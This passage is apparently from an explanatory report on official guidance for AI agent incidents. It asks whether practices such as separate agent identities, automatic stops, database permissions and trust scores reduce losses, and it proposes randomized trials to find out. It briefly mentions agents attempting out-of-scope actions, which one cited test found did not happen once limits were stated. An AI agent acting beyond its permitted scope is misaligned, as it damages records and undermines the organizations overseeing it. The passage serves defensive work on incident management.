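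Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that an organization that can't tell how far an incident has spread may suspend whole systems unnecessarily. Giving each agent its own identity helps staff identify the one at fault and stop it without stopping the others.

### Is there evidence that the practices reduce losses?

There is no good direct evidence yet that following the official guidance reduces losses from agent failures. The six-agency guidance reports no measured effect on losses and says that gaps in current tests make it "nearly impossible" to validate agents' security reliably. The October practices had been public for only seven weeks by early December, which is too short to show whether organizations that adopted them lost less.

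Adoption may also be low, though the evidence here is one practitioner's impression, not a survey. Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer who advises companies on data and security, writes that many organizations have tested plans for cyberattacks but few have updated them for AI incidents (Hengesbaugh (2026), in *Thought for the week*). NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes the tasks that remain after a May workshop with more than 400 participants. They include updating NIST's general guide to incident response and clarifying who is responsible when a developer, a company and a user are all involved.

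Some of the practices have indirect support. In Yang and colleagues' test, agents attempted no out-of-scope actions once each request stated its limits, which supports the October advice on clear instructions, at least for short tasks. Other measures don't need a trial to show that they can work, because a change doesn't happen if the database rejects it. A trial would still be needed to learn how often companies set the permissions correctly and how much work they lose to wrongful rejections. The case is weaker for recommendations such as giving agents trust scores, because a score prevents harm only if it falls before the agent does something wrong.

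A company could produce better evidence by choosing at random which teams get separate agent identities and automatic stops first, then comparing how many records are damaged and how many hours recovery takes. Serious incidents are rare, so a single company might need years to see a difference. Many companies could get an answer sooner by pooling their results, but they would first need a common way to score severity, which NIST, NSA and CISA list as future work.
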